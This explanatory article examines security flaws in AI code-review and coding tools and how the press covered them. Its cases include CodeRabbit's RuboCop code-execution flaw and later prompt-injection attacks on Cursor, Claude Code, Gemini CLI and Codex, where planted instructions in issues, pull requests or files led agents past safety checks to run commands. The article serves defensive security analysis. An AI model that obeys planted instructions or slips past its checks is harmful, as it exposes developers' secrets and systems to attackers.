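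In Amiet's write-up, the researchers stole CodeRabbit's secrets by getting RuboCop, one of its analysers, to load and run ordinary Ruby code. SC Media mistakenly attributed the theft to analysers that could pull in outside data containing "malicious prompts". A team that believed this might try to make its model harder to fool, which would not have stopped RuboCop from running the code.

PR-Agent was later renamed Qodo Merge, but SC Media gives the new name as "CodeEmerge", which sounds almost the same. Users of Qodo Merge could easily have read the article without realising it was about their tool.

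Slashdot, a discussion site popular with programmers, posted an excerpt from SC Media's article on 12 August. The excerpt kept Hamiel's most quotable lines but left out CodeRabbit, so readers got the conclusion without the evidence. It also left out Amiet and gave his job title to Hamiel. Hamiel had asked why all these old vulnerabilities were surfacing again, and one commenter replied "Are they?" The commenter also asked what vulnerability there could be if the AI didn't control anything. That was a fair question about the excerpt, but in the CodeRabbit attack, the software around the model exposed the keys even though the model controlled nothing.

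ReversingLabs got the mechanism mostly right, including the settings file that made RuboCop load a malicious add-on. But it reported that Amiet used CodeRabbit's access to repositories to send out the environment variables. He didn't need that access, because the variables were on CodeRabbit's own server.

The technical publisher O'Reilly (2025) covered the talk in a short paragraph of its conference round-up. It concluded that basic application security is still fundamental to AI security, which is close to Hamiel's own view. It also wrote that AI development tools were reintroducing well-known flaws "into modern applications". Readers could take this to mean the programs that developers write with the tools, but the flaws Amiet documented were in the tools themselves.

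O'Reilly's round-up was also more cheerful than SC Media's. It ended by describing the opening keynote, in which the security expert Mikko Hypponen argued that security is better than ever. This is compatible with Amiet's joke that anyone who wanted to know what hacking was like in the 1990s now had their chance, because security can improve overall while a new kind of product starts out far behind.

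Kudelski Security and ReversingLabs both sell security services or products, so they benefit when companies worry about AI tools. Amiet's write-up on Qodo invites readers to talk to Kudelski's experts, and ReversingLabs advertises a free trial above its article. This is little reason to doubt the specific flaws, since CodeRabbit and Qodo confirmed and fixed the most serious ones. It is more reason to be cautious about general claims on the state of AI tools, which no vendor has confirmed.

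### The essay with Gary Marcus

Marcus met Hamiel at Black Hat, and they wrote their essay the following week. They argue that language models and coding agents are giving attackers far more targets. Language models are easy to manipulate, and coding agents let a model act on a developer's behalf, for example by running commands or installing software. An attacker can therefore plant instructions and wait for an agent to read them.

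Most of their examples come from Rebecca Lynch and Rich Harang's Nvidia talk. They present the Kudelski research as "yet another variation on the theme", in which attackers go through developer tools instead of the agents.

Marcus and Hamiel conclude that even a thousand patches would not be enough, because there are too many variations. They think the best defence would be to avoid coding agents, but doubt that many developers will. They recommend that everyone else give agents less autonomy and less access to files. They compare this to telling people in an expensive part of Paris to lock their doors, which is good advice but may not stop a determined thief.

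Their pessimism is more justified for prompt injection than for the CodeRabbit flaw. An attacker can word a hostile instruction in endless ways, and no vendor can list them all. There may also be many ways to run code through an analyser, but a sandbox with no secrets in it protects against all of them, and CodeRabbit only had to move RuboCop into its existing one. The essay treats both problems as one, which makes the CodeRabbit flaw seem harder to fix than it was.

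A demonstration in NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* falls somewhere between the two. The researchers put a dangerous command in a bug report, and the coding agent Cursor refused to run it. They then opened a pull request that added a malicious package to the project. When a user asked Cursor to review open pull requests, it installed the package to test the changes, and the installation ran the researchers' code. Cursor chose to install the package, but the attack would also have worked on a human reviewer who installed it.

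### The vendors that never replied

According to SC Media, Hamiel told the Black Hat audience that AI vendors claim to take security seriously but "provide no way to report vulnerabilities". Amiet had roughly that experience with PR-Agent in 2024. The claim did not hold for CodeRabbit, which says Kudelski reported the flaw through CodeRabbit's vulnerability disclosure programme. The company also says it offers rewards and sends a first response within 24 hours on average.

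Amiet's more serious statement was that other vendors never replied and remained vulnerable. Marcus and Hamiel repeat it in their essay, but none of the three names these vendors or says how many there were, so readers can't check the statement and the vendors' customers can't act on it.

Keeping the names private may have protected users, since attackers would otherwise have known where to look. But Amiet had named PR-Agent in 2024 after six weeks of unanswered reports, and he doesn't explain why he treated the other vendors differently. His January 2026 write-up, part of a series on AI developer tools, includes flaws he had not published before. He names only Qodo in it, so readers can't tell from it who the silent vendors were.

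Other researchers at the conference did name a vendor that they thought had done too little. SC Media reports that when Lynch told Cursor's makers about Nvidia's attacks, they added optional safeguards instead of fixing the problems. Zenity had also got around Cursor's safeguards, and Cursor's makers replied that this was a known issue and advised changing the settings. These examples make Amiet's complaint more believable, although Cursor's makers did respond.

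### Would the flaws exist without AI?

Amiet's attack on CodeRabbit would still have worked if CodeRabbit had no language model. RuboCop would have loaded the same add-on on the same server, where it could access the same keys. Any service that runs analysers on strangers' code can make this mistake, even if it doesn't use AI. Qodo Merge's settings flaws didn't need a model either, and only its GitLab flaw relied on a model following an attacker's instructions.

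Some of the coverage supports this objection without stating it. BeyondMachines' *CodeRabbit patches remote code execution flaw exposing repositories* advises anyone who builds a system where users can enter code to isolate that code in a sandbox. This advice would be just as useful to a website that marks programming homework without using AI.

Hamiel told The AI Summit that adopting AI-powered software can "amplify and expose vulnerabilities", including ones that an organisation didn't have before. CodeRabbit launched in 2023 and gained more than 80,000 installations in about two years. Its customers granted it broad permissions to get AI reviews. Without demand for those reviews, the same mistake would probably have exposed far fewer repositories.

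That answer is convincing but incomplete without a comparison to older services. Companies that test or analyse code without AI can also hold keys to many customers' repositories. A customer's exposure may hardly have changed if they replaced one of those services with CodeRabbit and gave it the same permissions, but it went up if they added CodeRabbit to the services they already used. Readers can't tell from the number of installations which happened more often.

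The talk and its coverage tend to run together three claims that need different evidence:

- **AI tools contain old flaws.** The CodeRabbit and Qodo cases prove this for two vendors. They don't show how common such flaws are, because the researchers chose their targets and published where they succeeded.
- **AI adoption increases exposure to old flaws.** The cases support this in part. They show that AI tools put broad permissions for many customers behind one company's security, but they include no comparison with tools that don't use AI.
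- **AI-written code adds more old flaws.** The cases don't address this. Neither CodeRabbit's statement nor Amiet's write-ups attribute the faulty code to an AI.

SC Media quotes Amiet as saying in the talk that known vulnerabilities were appearing "at alarming rates" and that coding assistants and "vibe coding" were making the problem worse. Vibe coding means letting a model write a program and accepting the result with little checking. The article gives no figures. Testing whether AI tools make the problem worse would require counting the flaws in similar programs written with and without them.

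Both speakers also offered explanations that depend less on AI. Amiet conceded that many of the problems come from developers who don't know enough about security. According to ReversingLabs, Hamiel said AI coding tools reinforce whatever security practices a team already has, good or bad. If he is right, a careless team will make more mistakes with AI, but a careful team may not.

### What researchers found later

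Evidence from the roughly 13 months after the talk covers many more tools. In *AI coding tools exploded in 2025*, Lazzaro (2025) reviewed the year's security problems for Fortune. The article collects reported cases, interviews and company statements, but doesn't measure how often tools fail.

At Black Hat in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged tested each agent in its vendor's own repository with the default settings, so the vendors couldn't blame a customer's set-up. An attacker could start with a single GitHub issue, according to *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026). A stranger can usually open an issue on a public repository.

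| Case | What went wrong | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q (Fortune) | A hacker added harmful instructions for the model to the official extension | Both |
| Cursor, GitHub and Gemini (Fortune) | Attackers could slip instructions to the model | Prompt injection |
| Langflow (Fortune) | Outsiders could insert code without logging in | Conventional |
| Fake Cursor extension (Fortune) | A developer installed malware that looked like a real add-on | Conventional |
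| Claude Code (Novee) | A manipulated model issued commands that safety checks wrongly allowed | Both |
| Gemini CLI (Novee) | The tool trusted a repository's settings and ignored limits on commands | Both |
| Codex (Novee) | Instructions planted in one stage controlled a later stage with more power | Both |

In Fortune's review, the cases with reported victims or ongoing attacks involved conventional methods. The security company CrowdStrike saw several attackers use the flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, to steal credentials and install malware. Zak Cole, a developer for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, said the fake Cursor extension had emptied his crypto wallet.

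The altered version of Amazon Q was public for two days and contained instructions for the assistant to delete users' files, but Amazon said no customer resources were affected. The hacker reportedly wanted to embarrass Amazon. As of December 2025, Lazzaro had found no wide-scale attack through an AI coding tool.

Lazzaro's general explanation is that the problem lay more in how agents connect to outside data than in any particular tool. This makes sense for prompt injection, but not for Langflow, where the flaw was in the product itself and attackers didn't need to mislead a model.

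The Novee attacks are harder to sort because most of them combined the two causes. In Claude Code, a prompt injection made the model issue a command, which then had to pass 23 safety checks. The checks treated part of the command as harmless text, but the program that received it ran that part. After Anthropic patched this flaw, Meged found another. He found three in a row, each new one after the last was patched, much as Amiet had with Qodo's denylist. Microsoft (2026) had separately reported in June that Claude Code's GitHub integration could expose secrets when it processed untrusted content.

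Google's advisory on Gemini CLI, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026), separates the two causes. When the tool ran without a person present, it automatically trusted settings in the repository it was working on. An attacker could therefore use a hostile settings file to execute code remotely without misleading the model, as at CodeRabbit. In a mode that approved actions automatically, the tool also ignored the detailed limits on which commands it could run, which an attacker could exploit through prompt injection. Google gave the advisory the maximum severity score of 10 and changed both behaviours, though users still had to review their own workflows.

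In Codex, an attacker could get instructions written into a file that a later, more powerful stage trusted. OpenAI responded by separating the stages. Witts reports that the vendors patched all the flaws Meged presented.

Underhill says the common weakness is in the "harness", the software around a model that controls its tools and permissions. This supports Hamiel's view that most AI security is application security. But the objection that AI is incidental is weaker for these agents than for CodeRabbit, because their models choose which commands to run, while CodeRabbit's model could only write a comment. In the Claude Code attack, the faulty safety checks mattered because a model had followed instructions from a stranger's bug report.

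Sometimes the model is the main weakness. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack in which a user only had to ask an AI to assess an open-source library's code. Instructions spread across the library's files then led to remote code execution on the user's side. The task was much like CodeRabbit's, but this attack depended on misleading the model.

Conventional flaws also persist. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) described one shared by Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Users could tie a plugin to a fixed version to prevent unnoticed changes, but the plugin's owner could still replace it with malicious code.

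The closest parallel to CodeRabbit came in September 2026. 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드·코덱스·커서 등 AI 에이전트 8건 결함, .git 설정으로 명령 몰래 실행*, reported that Manifold Security had found eight flaws in seven coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. A repository's Git settings could make the agents run hidden commands, and four of the flaws were still unresolved.
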